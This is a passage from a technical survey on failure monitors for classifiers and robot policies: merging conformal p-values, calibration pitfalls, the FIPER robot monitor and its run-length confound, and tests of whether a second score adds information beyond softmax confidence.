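| Cucumber | pear, wrong | 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.002 |

With $\delta=0.05$, requiring both alarms to fire misses all three failures, because each raises only one score. Accepting either alarm catches all three, but may stop up to 10% of ordinary fruit. Halving both levels brings this limit back to 5%, but then misses the long apple.

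The levels don't have to be equal. Levels of 0.049 for uncertainty and 0.001 for distance also add up to 5%, and they catch all three failures, though they barely catch the long apple. The designer would have to fix this split before seeing the five items. *Aggregating Conformal Prediction Sets via α-Allocation* (2025) uses data to divide the error level among several scores and keeps only the labels that pass on every score. This is the either-rule applied to labels, since one score is enough to exclude a label.

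### Merging two p-values

Other rules merge the p-values into one number meant to be a p-value. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) treats the minimum, the maximum and the usual averages as members of one family. Each needs its own multiplier to remain valid when the relationship between the p-values is unknown. The table shows the results of merging p-values of 0.04 and 0.03.

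| Rule | Result | Valid for |
|---|---|---|
| The larger | 0.04 | any dependence |
| Twice the smaller (Bonferroni) | 0.06 | any dependence |
| Twice the average | 0.07 | any dependence |
| $e$ times the geometric mean | 0.094 | any dependence |
| The larger or twice the smaller, whichever is less (Simes) | 0.04 | independence and some positive dependence |
| $1-(1-\text{smaller})^2$ | 0.059 | independence |
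| Fisher's method | 0.009 | independence |

Taking the larger p-value works well here because the two are close, but it fails on the lemon. Choosing the more favourable rule after seeing the p-values amounts to using the Simes rule, which requires an assumption about how the two p-values depend on each other.

Fisher's method multiplies the two p-values to get $q$, then computes the merged p-value as $q(1-\ln q)$, which here is $0.0012\times7.73=0.009$. The result is so small because the method assumes that the p-values are independent. Two scores from the same network rarely are independent, and the pair in CORE, for example, was correlated.

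In the extreme case, the second score is a copy of the first and adds no evidence, yet Fisher's method combines two p-values of 0.035 into 0.009. A monitor using this method would stop 9.3% of ordinary inputs at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, and 3.6% at a nominal rate of 1%.

Recent work chooses the rule for combining p-values according to what is known about their dependence. *Offline changepoint localization using a matrix of conformal p-values* (2025) looks for the moment when a data series changed, using one p-value for the data before a candidate moment and one for the data after it. It combines them as $1-(1-\text{smaller})^2$ when they are independent and as twice the smaller otherwise. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) merges p-values from several images of the same object and lists which results suit independent, positively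 dependent, exchangeable and arbitrarily dependent p-values.

*MATCH* (2026) compares rules for merging p-values from repeated runs of a statistical test. The Cauchy combination, which gives great weight to very small p-values, had the highest detection rate, followed by the Bonferroni rule. The false-alarm rate stayed close to the nominal rate in these simulations, but they did not involve failure monitors.

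Taking the larger p-value is also useful when there are several calibration sets. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) computes one p-value for each data source and keeps the largest. A monitor for three hospitals could use this rule to raise an alarm only when an input looks unusual compared with each hospital's calibration data. Its false-alarm limit would hold at each hospital and for any mixture of their patients.

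### Merging first and calibrating afterwards

A designer can avoid the question of dependence by merging the scores before calibration:

1. Fix the merging rule, including any weights, averages and standard deviations, on a tuning set.
2. Compute the merged score for every input in a separate calibration set.
3. Compute one conformal p-value from the merged score.

No multiplier is needed because there is now only one test. The calibration inputs already reflect how often the two scores are high together. This works for a sum, SIRC or a learned regression, and also for Fisher's product if its p-values come from the tuning set. In the example with the copied score, calibrating the product raises the p-value from 0.009 back to about 0.035.

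The guarantee requires separate inputs for tuning and calibration. Weights fitted to the calibration inputs can make those inputs score lower than new ones, which sets the threshold too low. Training an extra classifier on the calibration labels had a similar effect in LATA's experiments.

Calibrating the threshold can't make up for a bad choice of how to merge the scores. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two independent scores that follow a standard normal distribution on ordinary inputs. Suppose OOD inputs raise the first score by 1 on average and lower the second by 1. The sum then has the same distribution on OOD inputs as on ordinary ones, so at a false-alarm rate of 10% it catches only 10% of OOD inputs. Separate alarms, each set to a 5% false-alarm rate, together catch 26%. If OOD inputs raise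 both scores by 1, the sum catches 55% and the separate alarms catch 45%. The lemon resembles the first case, since its distance is extreme but its uncertainty is below average.

### Detectors with many scores

Magesh and colleagues built a detector that accepts any number of scores $K$, however they depend on one another. It sorts their p-values from smallest to largest and raises an alarm if, for any $i$, the $i$-th one is at most

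$$\frac{i\,\alpha}{K\,(1+\epsilon)\,(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1K)}.$$

The sum in the denominator allows for any dependence. The factor $1+\epsilon$ allows for an unlucky calibration set, so if the set in use is large enough, the limit $\alpha$ holds for it with high probability. A smaller $\epsilon$ makes the detector more sensitive but requires more calibration inputs.

This double protection makes the detector cautious. With two scores, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\epsilon=1$, it raises an alarm only if the smaller p-value is at most 0.017 or the larger is at most 0.033. P-values of 0.03 and 0.04 raise no alarm, although they would under the Bonferroni rule.

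The detector combined up to 11 scores, including the energy score and, at several layers, Mahalanobis distances and measures of feature correlations. The team used 5,000 images for calibration and compared methods at a false-alarm rate of 10%. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and a DenseNet network, energy alone detected between 42% and 97% of OOD images, depending on the OOD dataset. A single Mahalanobis distance detected between 83% and 93%, and the full combination between 95% and 98%.

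Adding energy to the Mahalanobis distances alone is a closer test of combining uncertainty with non-conformity. With DenseNet, this raised detection by 0.9 to 2.9 points on the four OOD datasets. With ResNet34, it raised detection by 4.0 points on house numbers and changed it by less than half a point on the other three. Most of the OOD images that energy could detect were already detectable from the distances. None of these tests measured detection of misclassified in-distribution images.

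In *Polysemantic Dropout*, Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) apply p-value merging to two medical language models. Their non-conformity score depends on how many neurons in a layer they must switch off before the model's answer changes. They expect answers to unfamiliar questions to change sooner. Merging the p-values from three layers improved OOD detection over every baseline, including a majority vote among the layers.

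Gupta and colleagues say that the vote has no false-alarm guarantee, but a weaker limit applies. If each of three layers raises false alarms at a rate of at most $\delta$, at least two raise them together at a rate of at most $1.5\delta$.

One of Gupta and colleagues' four merging rules lacks the guarantee they claim for it. It multiplies the harmonic mean of $K$ p-values by $\ln K$, which is 1.1 for three layers. *Combining p-values via averaging* (2012) shows that this multiplier is correct only as $K$ tends to infinity and that moderate values of $K$ need a larger one. In the experiments, false alarms stayed within the limit for one language model but exceeded it at high thresholds for the other. Gupta and colleagues attribute the excess to the calibration data.

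### What the limit covers

The guarantee applies to the rate of alarms on inputs like those in the calibration set, not to the share of failures caught. Magesh and colleagues point out that no theory can guarantee a detection rate without information about the out-of-distribution inputs that will arrive.

The limit also counts some useful alarms as false. The original fruit monitor raised an alarm when uncertainty exceeded 0.3, which would stop about 20% of ordinary apples and pears. The classifier mislabels about two in five of these, and the alarms on the mislabeled fruit are correct if the aim is to detect failures. A designer who has labels can choose to calibrate on only the inputs that the model got right. The guarantee then limits alarms on correct predictions of the same kind, which is closer to what a failure monitor needs.

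Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. If one input in 1,000 is a failure and the monitor catches every failure, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about ten false alarms for each correct one.

When inputs arrive in batches, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can instead limit the expected share of alarms that are false. It sorts the p-values of all $m$ inputs, finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest is at most $i\alpha/m$, and flags the $i$ inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this limit holds on average even though all the p-values share one calibration set.

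Making the limit hold for 90% of calibration sets can mean missing many more outliers. Bates and colleagues ran a version of the procedure on data with 10% outliers and allowed 20% of alarms to be false. Their correction lowered the share of outliers caught from 68% to 61% on credit-card fraud, and from 42% to 10% on handwritten digits, which had a smaller calibration set.

### When the calibration set is contaminated

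Calibration data may contain inputs that the monitor should catch. These usually have high scores, so they raise the threshold and make alarms rarer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 calibration inputs are outliers that score above all the others. At $\alpha=0.1$, the top 100 scores include all 50 outliers and 50 of the 950 ordinary inputs, so the false-alarm rate is about 5%. At $\alpha=0.01$, the threshold is the tenth-highest outlier score, and the monitor catches only about a fifth of new outliers of the same kind.

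In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) measured this effect with CIFAR-10 images as ordinary inputs and six other image collections as outliers. They targeted a 1% false-alarm rate, and outliers made up 5% of the training and calibration images.

| Calibration set | False-alarm rate | Outliers caught, relative to no cleaning |
|---|---|---|
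| Left as it was | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| Highest 5% of scores deleted | 3.6% | 4.2 |
| 50 highest scores checked by hand, outliers removed | 0.8% | 1.8 |
| All outliers removed | 0.9% | 2.0 |

Deleting the highest scores without checking them also removes ordinary inputs, which sets the threshold too low. Checking the top 50 by hand recovered most of the lost detection without exceeding the target false-alarm rate.

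The overall alarm rate may not reveal contamination of the calibration set. If the inputs in deployment include the same 5% of outliers as the calibration set, the two are exchangeable, so the monitor stops a share $\alpha$ of all inputs, as planned. Inspecting the highest-scoring calibration inputs is a better check.

### When the calibration set is too small

The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a monitor with fewer than 99 calibration inputs can never raise an alarm at $\alpha=0.01$. Bashari and colleagues calibrated on a random sample of 50 hand-checked images with the outliers removed, and detected nothing at that level. A monitor that doubles the smaller of two p-values needs at least 199 calibration inputs to raise an alarm at the same level.

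With small calibration sets, rounding can also push the false-alarm rate below the permitted rate. With 80 inputs and $\alpha=0.02$, only a score above every calibration score raises an alarm, which happens on 1.2% of ordinary inputs. A designer can detect both problems before deployment by computing $\lfloor(n+1)\alpha\rfloor$. If the result is 0, there will be no alarms, and if it is 1 or 2, the rate depends heavily on one or two calibration inputs.

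### When the calibration set goes stale

If ordinary inputs haven't changed since calibration, the p-values recorded during deployment should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=0.1$ and 999 calibration inputs, about 100 of 1,000 new inputs should trigger alarms. The standard deviation of this count is about 13, including the variation between calibration sets, so 150 alarms would be clear evidence of a change.

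Fisher's method is a poor way to combine all the recorded p-values for this check, because chance variation in the calibration set shifts them all in the same direction. Bates and colleagues show that, with three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs, a test with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate wrongly detects a change about 20% of the time. They also give a corrected version of the test.

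More alarms may mean that harmless inputs have changed, in which case the monitor needs new calibration data. They may also mean that more predictions are failing and the alarms are correct. Labelling a sample of the flagged inputs can distinguish the two cases. If predictions are failing, recalibrating without this check would add the new failures to the calibration set and raise the threshold.

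These checks could miss a change like the pollution sensor's in winter if the scores use no labels. Ali and colleagues check for such changes once labels arrive. They divide the inputs into regions and compare each new error with calibration errors from the same region, which gives one p-value per example. Doubling the average p-value in a region gives a valid test for that region, and a further step limits the expected share of flagged regions that have not changed. If a label is only partly known, the method uses the lowest score that any of the possible labels would give.

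Doubling the average p-value keeps the false-alarm rate within the chosen limit however the p-values depend on each other, but it makes the test insensitive. The average is about 0.5 when nothing has changed, and it must fall to 0.025 before the test reports a change at the 5% level. Nearly every new error in the region would have to rank among the largest calibration errors, so a model could get considerably worse without triggering an alarm.

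## When to require both alarms: failure monitors for robots

Robots provide a clear test of combined alarms because anyone can see whether a robot finished its task. In this section, a failure is a task still unfinished when time runs out. Causing failures on purpose can damage the robot or hurt someone, so designers often have only successful runs for calibration. Robots also handle many unfamiliar scenes well, so non-conformity alone is a poor alarm.

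This problem arises in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), which altered at least half of its simulated test scenes, for example by resizing blocks and moving targets. In a block-sorting task, the robot succeeded in 89% of ordinary runs and 57% of altered ones. A perfect detector of altered scenes would catch 92% of the failures but stop 66% of the successful runs. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, would be 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. On the other two simulated tasks it would be 0.59 and 0.56.

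Their monitor, FIPER, therefore raises an alarm only when the scene looks unfamiliar and the robot also seems unsure what to do.

### How FIPER works

FIPER monitors a policy, a network that has learned from human demonstrations to choose a robot's actions. The policy uses camera images and the robot's position to generate a short sequence of actions. The robot carries out the first few, and the policy then generates a new sequence. Each sequence starts from random noise, so the same images and position can lead to different sequences.

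The non-conformity score comes from random network distillation, which uses two extra networks. One, $g$, has random weights that never change. The other, $f$, learns to copy $g$'s outputs on observations from successful runs. If $h$ is the policy's internal features for an observation, the score is

$$s_{\text{obs}} = \lVert f(h) - g(h) \rVert.$$

The outputs of $g$ are meaningless in themselves, but $f$ has learned to copy them only for familiar observations, so the mismatch should grow on unfamiliar ones. Using the policy's features instead of raw images hides visual details that the policy ignores, and Römer and colleagues found that this worked much better. It also hides any change that the policy should have noticed but did not.

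The uncertainty score is the entropy of sampled action sequences. FIPER generates between 30 and 256 sequences for the same observation and divides the space around the gripper into cells. For each future step $i$, it computes the share $p_{i,c}$ of sequences that put the gripper in cell $c$. The score is

$$s_{\text{act}} = -\sum_i \sum_c p_{i,c}\log_2 p_{i,c}.$$

Entropy suits robots better than variance because there may be several good ways to do a task. Suppose half of the sequences pass an obstacle 10 cm to the left and half 10 cm to the right. The variance is 100 cm², but the entropy at that step is only 1 bit. If the sequences instead spread evenly over eight neighbouring 1 cm cells, the variance is about 5 cm² and the entropy is 3 bits. Only entropy is higher in the second case, where the policy is less certain. However, entropy does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.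 If the demonstrations varied a lot, entropy is high in successful runs too, which raises the threshold and can hide failures.

FIPER then adds up each score over a sliding window of recent steps, because policies often recover from brief anomalies. Scores of 1, 1, 6, 1 and 1 add up to 10, while five scores of 3 add up to 15, so a threshold of 12 on the sum would flag only the lasting deviation. A threshold of 5 on single steps would instead flag only the spike. When Römer and colleagues used only the current step, the monitor stopped most successful runs.

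Both scores change in the course of a normal run and are often lowest at the start. Römer and colleagues compared three kinds of threshold, each calibrated on successful runs:

- A constant threshold is a high quantile of the highest scores reached in each calibration run.
- A band follows the average score over time and adds a margin wide enough to contain most calibration runs from start to finish.
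- A time-varying threshold is a separate quantile for each step. The paper's appendix describes it differently, as the average at that step plus a multiple of the standard deviation.

FIPER raises an alarm when both sums exceed their thresholds at the same step. Römer and colleagues also tried a weighted combination of the two normalised scores, which did not perform better and required another setting for each task.

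### What requiring both alarms gained

The tests covered three simulated tasks and two tasks on real robots. In simulation, a robot sorted blocks, stacked blocks or pushed a T-shaped object into place (PushT). The real robots folded a rope into a pretzel and pushed a chair under a table. Calibration used 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. The table shows balanced accuracy, which Römer and colleagues averaged over ten nominal false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%.

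| Task | Test runs | Observation score | Action score | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 400 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stacking | 800 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| PushT | 300 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Pretzel | 20 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Chair | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average | | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

On average, the action score alone and its combination with the observation score both caught 92% of failures. The combination raised fewer false alarms: 65% of successful runs had none, compared with 56% for the action score. About three quarters of that improvement came from the chair task, where the share of successful runs without a false alarm rose from 60% to 93%. But that task had only 20 test runs, about two thirds of them successful, so the difference is about four runs. On the 1,500 simulated runs, adding the observation score raised balanced accuracy by at most 0.01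 per task.

Requiring both alarms also made detection slower. For the failures it caught, the combination raised its alarm after an average of 30% of the maximum run length, compared with 18% for the observation score and 25% for the action score. Römer and colleagues therefore propose timestep-wise accuracy, which scores a caught failure lower the later the alarm comes. The combination averaged 0.65 on this measure, and the action score averaged 0.63.

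The combination's main advantage over the other monitors was that it never did badly, though single scores did better on some tasks. On the pretzel task, the action score had a timestep-wise accuracy of 0.75, against 0.68 for the combination, because its alarms came much earlier. On stacking, the distance from an observation's features to the nearest cluster of familiar features had a balanced accuracy of 0.75, against 0.73 for the combination. The same distance was useless on the chair task, where it flagged every run.

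### Both or either

Römer and colleagues also compared the rule that requires both alarms with one that accepts either. The table shows the measured rates and the total penalty for each rule, assuming that 100 of 1,000 runs would fail without intervention and that every alarm on a failing run prevents the failure. Each false alarm adds a penalty of 1, and each missed failure adds a penalty of $C$.

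| Rule and threshold | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Cost, $C=5$ | Cost, $C=20$ | Cost, $C=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, constant | 59% | 87% | 322 | 937 | 4,217 |
| Both, band | 72% | 84% | **284** | 704 | 2,944 |
| Both, time-varying | 91% | 65% | 360 | **495** | 1,215 |
| Either, constant | 93% | 43% | 548 | 653 | 1,213 |
| Either, band | 98% | 18% | 748 | 778 | 938 |
| Either, time-varying | 100% | 5% | 855 | 855 | **855** |

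For example, requiring both alarms with time-varying thresholds misses 9 failures and stops 315 successful runs. Stopping when either alarm fires misses no failures but stops 855 successful runs. If one missed failure is as bad as $C$ stopped successful runs, the two rules are equally bad when $9C + 315 = 855$, which gives $C = 60$.

In general, let $\pi$ be the share of runs that fail. Accepting either alarm is the cheaper rule when

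$$\frac{\text{cost of a missed failure}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{\text{extra share of successes stopped}}{\text{extra share of failures caught}}.$$

With the time-varying thresholds, the last fraction is 0.60/0.09, or about 6.7. If one run in ten fails, the either-rule is justified only when a missed failure is at least 60 times as bad as a false alarm. If half of all runs fail, 6.7 times is enough. The either-rule therefore suits a robot that could injure someone. Requiring both alarms is better for a warehouse robot whose mistakes do little harm but whose alarms each need a manual check.

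Assuming that every alarm prevents the failure favours the slower rule, because an alarm doesn't help if it comes after the robot has dropped the object. The true break-even point may therefore be lower where failures happen early.

Comparing the rules at the same thresholds also puts the either-rule at a disadvantage, because it raises a false alarm whenever either score does. With time-varying thresholds, 95% of successful runs raised at least one alarm and 35% raised both at once. The two scores' separate false-alarm rates must therefore add up to at least 130%, an average of at least 65%. These thresholds are far too low for a rule that needs only one alarm. At a cost of $C=100$, the either-rule does best in the table but is hardly better than stopping every run, which would cost 900.

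Comparing rules that catch about the same share of failures is fairer. Accepting either alarm with constant thresholds caught 93% of failures and stopped 57% of successes, while requiring both with time-varying thresholds caught 91% and stopped 35%. This still favours requiring both, but the two rules also used different kinds of threshold. No rule that accepted either alarm stopped as few as 35% of successes, so the results don't show how many failures such a strict version would catch.

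### Weaknesses in the evidence

FIPER scores best with time-varying thresholds, which do not guarantee a limit on false alarms over a whole run. They control the false-alarm rate at each step separately, so the risk accumulates. If each of 20 steps had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of successful runs would raise at least one. The sliding window makes neighbouring steps similar, which slows the accumulation but does not stop it. With the constant threshold or the band, the chosen level limits the share of successful runs that ever raise an alarm, and this limit still holds when both alarms are required.

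Even the constant threshold lacks a guarantee at most of the false-alarm rates tested on real robots. With 10 calibration runs, a monitor that keeps the guarantee can raise an alarm only if the permitted false-alarm rate is at least 1/11, or 9.1%. Of the ten rates tested, from 1% to 10%, only 10% is high enough. Römer and colleagues also trained the observation score on the runs they used for calibration, which can make its threshold too low.

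Time-varying thresholds rely on successful runs following a similar schedule, so a robot that grasps an object on its second try may look abnormal for the rest of the run. Thresholds for late steps are also hard to calibrate because few successful runs last that long.

Römer and colleagues chose the window sizes and the kind of threshold based on timestep-wise accuracy across the same five tasks on which they report results. The single scores had the same advantage, so this alone does not explain the combination's lead. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *EgoOddball*, an audit of robot monitors. They reran FIPER's code and reproduced its published results to within 0.05. When they chose the settings on one half of the test runs and evaluated on the other, timestep-wise accuracy fell by 0.04 on average and by 0.15 on the pretzel task, while balanced accuracy fell by only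 0.003.

The chosen windows were 25 and 50 steps long, but the longest PushT run lasted 38 steps and the longest chair run 22. On these tasks, a 50-step window adds up the score over the entire run. Römer and colleagues had argued against such running totals, which they said detect failures mainly by run length.

Run length is a strong signal in these tests because a successful run stops when the task is done, while a failed one usually continues until time runs out. Li and colleagues tested a clock that uses no images or actions and raises an alarm when a run has lasted unusually long compared with the calibration runs. On PushT, its balanced accuracy was 0.97, against 0.71 for FIPER. The clock also did better on sorting and slightly better on the chair, tied on the pretzel, and was clearly worse only on stacking. Its average over the five tasks was 0.81, against 0.78 for FIPER.

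To check the cause, Li and colleagues ran a different robot policy on 816 new simulated runs. Changing only the rule for when a run ends raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 0.50 to 0.97. The problem extends beyond FIPER. In 21 of 25 published sets of runs from three monitoring projects, an alarm based on run length alone could reach a balanced accuracy of at least 0.76.

The clock raises its alarms late, which lowers its timestep-wise accuracy. On that measure, it was never significantly better than FIPER and was clearly worse on the stacking and pretzel tasks. FIPER therefore detects something besides elapsed time, though not on every task.

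A stricter test compares only runs still in progress at the same step, which gives the clock a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.5. At a quarter of the maximum length, FIPER scored 0.547 on sorting and 0.601 on stacking. The observation score alone did at least as well, with 0.575 and 0.650. On PushT, FIPER was no better than chance at any point tested. These results are weak support for requiring both alarms if the aim is to warn early.

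### Later monitors with a single score

Many newer monitors are used with vision-language-action models, which are policies that follow written instructions and can attempt many tasks. These models encounter such varied scenes and tasks that novelty may be an even weaker sign of failure. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to predict failure from the policy's internal features, using both successful and failed runs. On tasks left out of training, its better version had an average AUROC of 0.78 across four combinations of policy and simulator, compared with 0.74 for nearest-neighbour distance, 0.71 for the variance of ten sampled actions and 0.66 for random network distillation.

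SAFE did not do better in every case. With one policy, the variance of the gripper commands had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.73 for SAFE's better version. But SAFE slowed the policy much less, adding under a millisecond per decision, while sampling ten actions instead of one made the same policy about 1.5 times slower. SAFE's main drawback is that it requires collecting failures, which FIPER's approach is meant to avoid. The real-robot experiment used 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks. A score learned from failures can also combine several kinds of evidence in the features, so a single output does not mean that one kind of signal was enough.

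Other monitors need no examples of failure and focus on epistemic uncertainty. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, make small random changes to a policy's weights and measure how much the planned actions differ. They keep the policy's random noise fixed so that only the weight changes can cause these differences. They compare this score with versions of FIPER's two scores on 6,000 simulated runs, covering 12 combinations of task set and altered positions, backgrounds or objects.

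| Score | Average AUROC, 12 simulated shifts | AUROC, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Weight perturbation | 0.866 | 0.862 |
| Action entropy | 0.843 | 0.716 |
| Random network distillation | 0.736 | 0.948 |

Weight perturbation and action entropy each had the highest AUROC on five of the 12 simulated shifts, and novelty scores were best on the other two. On the real robot, which was trained to pick up a green cup and tested on a black one, random network distillation was clearly best, although the test had only 50 runs. A designer who chose a single score based on the simulations would have picked a weaker one for this robot.

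These reversals suggest that the scores contain different information, but they don't support requiring both alarms. A rule that requires both misses every failure that either score misses, so one weak score would weaken the whole monitor. On one simulated shift, random network distillation had an AUROC of only 0.54. Lee and Har tested the scores only separately.

FIPER's first author also worked on a monitor that uses one score. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) train a small ensemble of policies that turn random noise into actions step by step. They measure how much the ensemble members disagree about the direction of each step, and report accuracy 8 percentage points higher than that of existing methods. They argue that unfamiliar observations alone are not a reliable sign of failure for such policies, which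 was also FIPER's reason for requiring a second alarm.

*Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) uses FIPER's test procedure with a different epistemic score. On nine simulated tasks, it reached an accuracy of 0.79 and a timestep-wise accuracy of 0.64, close to FIPER's 0.78 and 0.65. The tasks and policies differ, so the similar numbers don't show that one score works as well as two.

Ward and colleagues tested their world-model score on 2,560 simulated runs of the PushT task. The score was generally higher when they had changed the object's colour or friction. They compared it with other scores only on a two-armed robot handling cables, with 7 normal runs and 9 failures. The model's uncertainty classified 92% of runs correctly, compared with 89% for a score based on how probable the robot's state was under normal operation. One run is 6 percentage points, so this 3-point difference means little.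 A technician steered the robot remotely, so there was no policy from which to compute action entropy as a second score. They also warn that harmless changes, such as a new background colour, may cause false alarms.

Some failures may raise neither of FIPER's scores. A robot might confidently put a cup in the wrong place while moving normally and seeing nothing unfamiliar. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) designed *Robot-WATCHDOG* for such mistakes. It tracks the objects in a scene and adds two terms, one for how far each object strays from its path in the demonstrations and one for how much the relations between the objects' movements have changed.

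Rolland and colleagues measured the correlation between alarms and failures, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Their monitor scored 0.68 and 0.64 on two datasets, compared with 0.22 and 0.33 for the best monitors that did not use their object tracking. They call FIPER's requirement for both alarms brittle but did not include FIPER in the comparison. Their score also combines two signals, although both measure non-conformity. The large gain came from tracking the right objects, which neither of FIPER's rules for combining alarms could replace.

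The single-score results are therefore stronger evidence that a robot monitor can work well with one signal than that a second signal wouldn't help. Most of them compare one score with another, without adding a second score to the best one. Work on combined signals also continues in *ReAP* (2026), which learns to recognise failure from camera images and then estimates whether the robot's next actions would lead to it, so its monitor uses both the current scene and the planned actions.

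## Testing whether a second score adds information

A second score helps a monitor only if it still predicts failure among inputs that have the same first score. Most of the later robot experiments compared two scores with each other, which doesn't show whether a monitor should use both. In this section, a failure is a wrong label. In tests that mix in OOD images, accepting one is also a failure.

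### The redundancy condition

Let $u$ be the first score, $v$ the second, and $Z=1$ for a failure. The second score is redundant if

$$P(Z=1\mid u,v)=P(Z=1\mid u)$$

for every pair of values. No rule can rank inputs better than their probability of failure does. If that probability stays the same when $v$ is added, so does the best possible AUROC. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove a version of this in which $u$ is the full set of logits.

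In this invented example, a redundant score looks useful:

| Softmax confidence | Second score | Predictions | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| High | High | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Low | Low | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| Low | High | 800 | 360 | 45% |

Across all 2,000 predictions, the second score has an AUROC of 0.66, but it only provides a less accurate version of the information already in confidence. Among predictions with the same confidence, the failure rate is the same whether the second score is low or high.

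Conversely, a score that does badly alone may still help if it predicts failure at a given level of confidence.

### A test procedure

A designer with labelled examples can test for redundancy in four steps:

1. Split the examples into a tuning set and a test set, keeping related ones, such as scans of the same patient, together.
2. Sort the test examples by the first score and divide them into bins, for instance tenths. Compute the second score's AUROC within each bin and average the results. A value near 0.5 suggests redundancy.
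3. On the tuning set, fit one rule that uses the first score and another that uses both. Compare them on the test set, with a confidence interval for the difference.
4. Repeat the comparison for each kind of shift expected in use, including shifts that the tuning set does not contain.

The second step needs many failures. In a bin with five failures and five successes, the AUROC of an uninformative score has a standard error of about 0.19, so the AUROC is meaningful only when averaged over many bins.

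Wide bins can also make a redundant score look useful, because the first score still varies inside them. If the true risk in a bin ranges evenly from 30% to 50%, an exact copy of the first score has an AUROC of 0.57 in that bin. Computing the first score's AUROC within the bins reveals this problem.

The third step measures how much a monitor would gain from the second score, but only for the type of rule fitted. A logistic regression that adds the two scores could miss the benefit of a second score that matters only at extreme values, which is the case SIRC was designed for.

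### Softmax confidence as the first score

The first score should be strong, or the second may only make up for its weaknesses. Softmax confidence is the obvious choice. Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from the four fields that study a classifier's failures, and a plain softmax score was the best overall. Their tests included tissue slides, wildlife photographs, corrupted images, unfamiliar subclasses and entirely new classes.

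They also objected to the usual way of testing OOD detectors, which counts accepting a familiar image as correct even when the classifier mislabels it.

Results in medical imaging were similar. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six datasets. No advanced method consistently beat softmax confidence at detecting errors on familiar data, and methods that were better at OOD detection were not reliably better at detecting errors. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) tested 24 OOD detectors on 14 medical datasets and found that conclusions from everyday photographs did not hold for medical images.

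According to Kalita and Singh, no score performed best in every setting in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification under Realistic Distribution Shifts*, a 2026 benchmark by Steinmetz, Frouin and colleagues.

### Does stability under small changes add anything?

Kalita and Singh directly tested the addition of a second score, which they based on consistency. They made six altered copies of each image. One was rotated by two degrees, and the others were slightly brighter, higher in contrast, noisier, blurred or compressed. Label stability is the share of copies that keep the original label. The consistency score is the average of label stability and one minus the mean change in confidence, so a low score is suspicious. The redundancy test applies to any second score, including this one, which isn't a distance from reference data.

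There is a mathematical reason to expect redundancy. Let the margin $\gamma$ be the gap between the two largest logits, and let $\Delta$ be the change in the logits caused by one alteration. For some class $j$ to overtake the predicted class $\hat y$, it must gain at least $\gamma$ on it, so

$$\gamma\le\Delta_j-\Delta_{\hat y}\le\sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert.$$

With a margin of 3, for example, the label can change only if $\Delta$ has a length of at least 2.1. Whether a label changes therefore depends on the original logits, which the monitor already has, and on $\Delta$. Consistency adds information only if $\Delta$ tends to differ between right and wrong predictions with the same logits.

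On unaltered test images, a second score added hardly any information to the margin. Kalita and Singh divided the images from 84 runs into ten bins by margin. Within bins, the average size of $\Delta$ predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, and label stability with an AUROC of 0.535. Adding both to a logistic regression on the margin raised its AUROC by 0.003.

Consistency was also the weaker score when used alone. Kalita and Singh ran 201 evaluations on five groups of models. One group consisted of frozen convolutional networks, which keep the features learned on ImageNet and train only a new final layer. Consistency detected their errors with an AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for softmax confidence, a difference of 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073). In the other four groups, its AUROC was lower by 0.016 to 0.087. It also took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

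Averaging can be a better use of the extra computation. For networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the mean confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies of each image had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for ordinary softmax confidence. In another group of models, the two scores tied.

The inequality can also certify that small changes won't alter a label. A designer measures $\sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$ on unlabelled calibration images, takes the largest value for each image, and uses these values to set a conformal threshold. An image whose margin exceeds the threshold gets a certificate. The guarantee covers the label's stability but not its correctness. At a 5% limit, 23% of images qualified, and the classifier labelled 98.9% of these correctly, compared with 82.6% of the rest. This difference in accuracy comes from confidence, because the certificate is only a threshold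 on the margin.

A wrong label can be stable. One classifier was trained on retinal scans of which 8% showed drusen, a type of deposit, but its test set contained equal numbers of all four classes. It recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong labels for them were as stable as its other labels. Correcting the class frequencies was part of the remedy, and it raised the average recognition rate across the retinal models from 14% to 53%.

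### Where the addition helped

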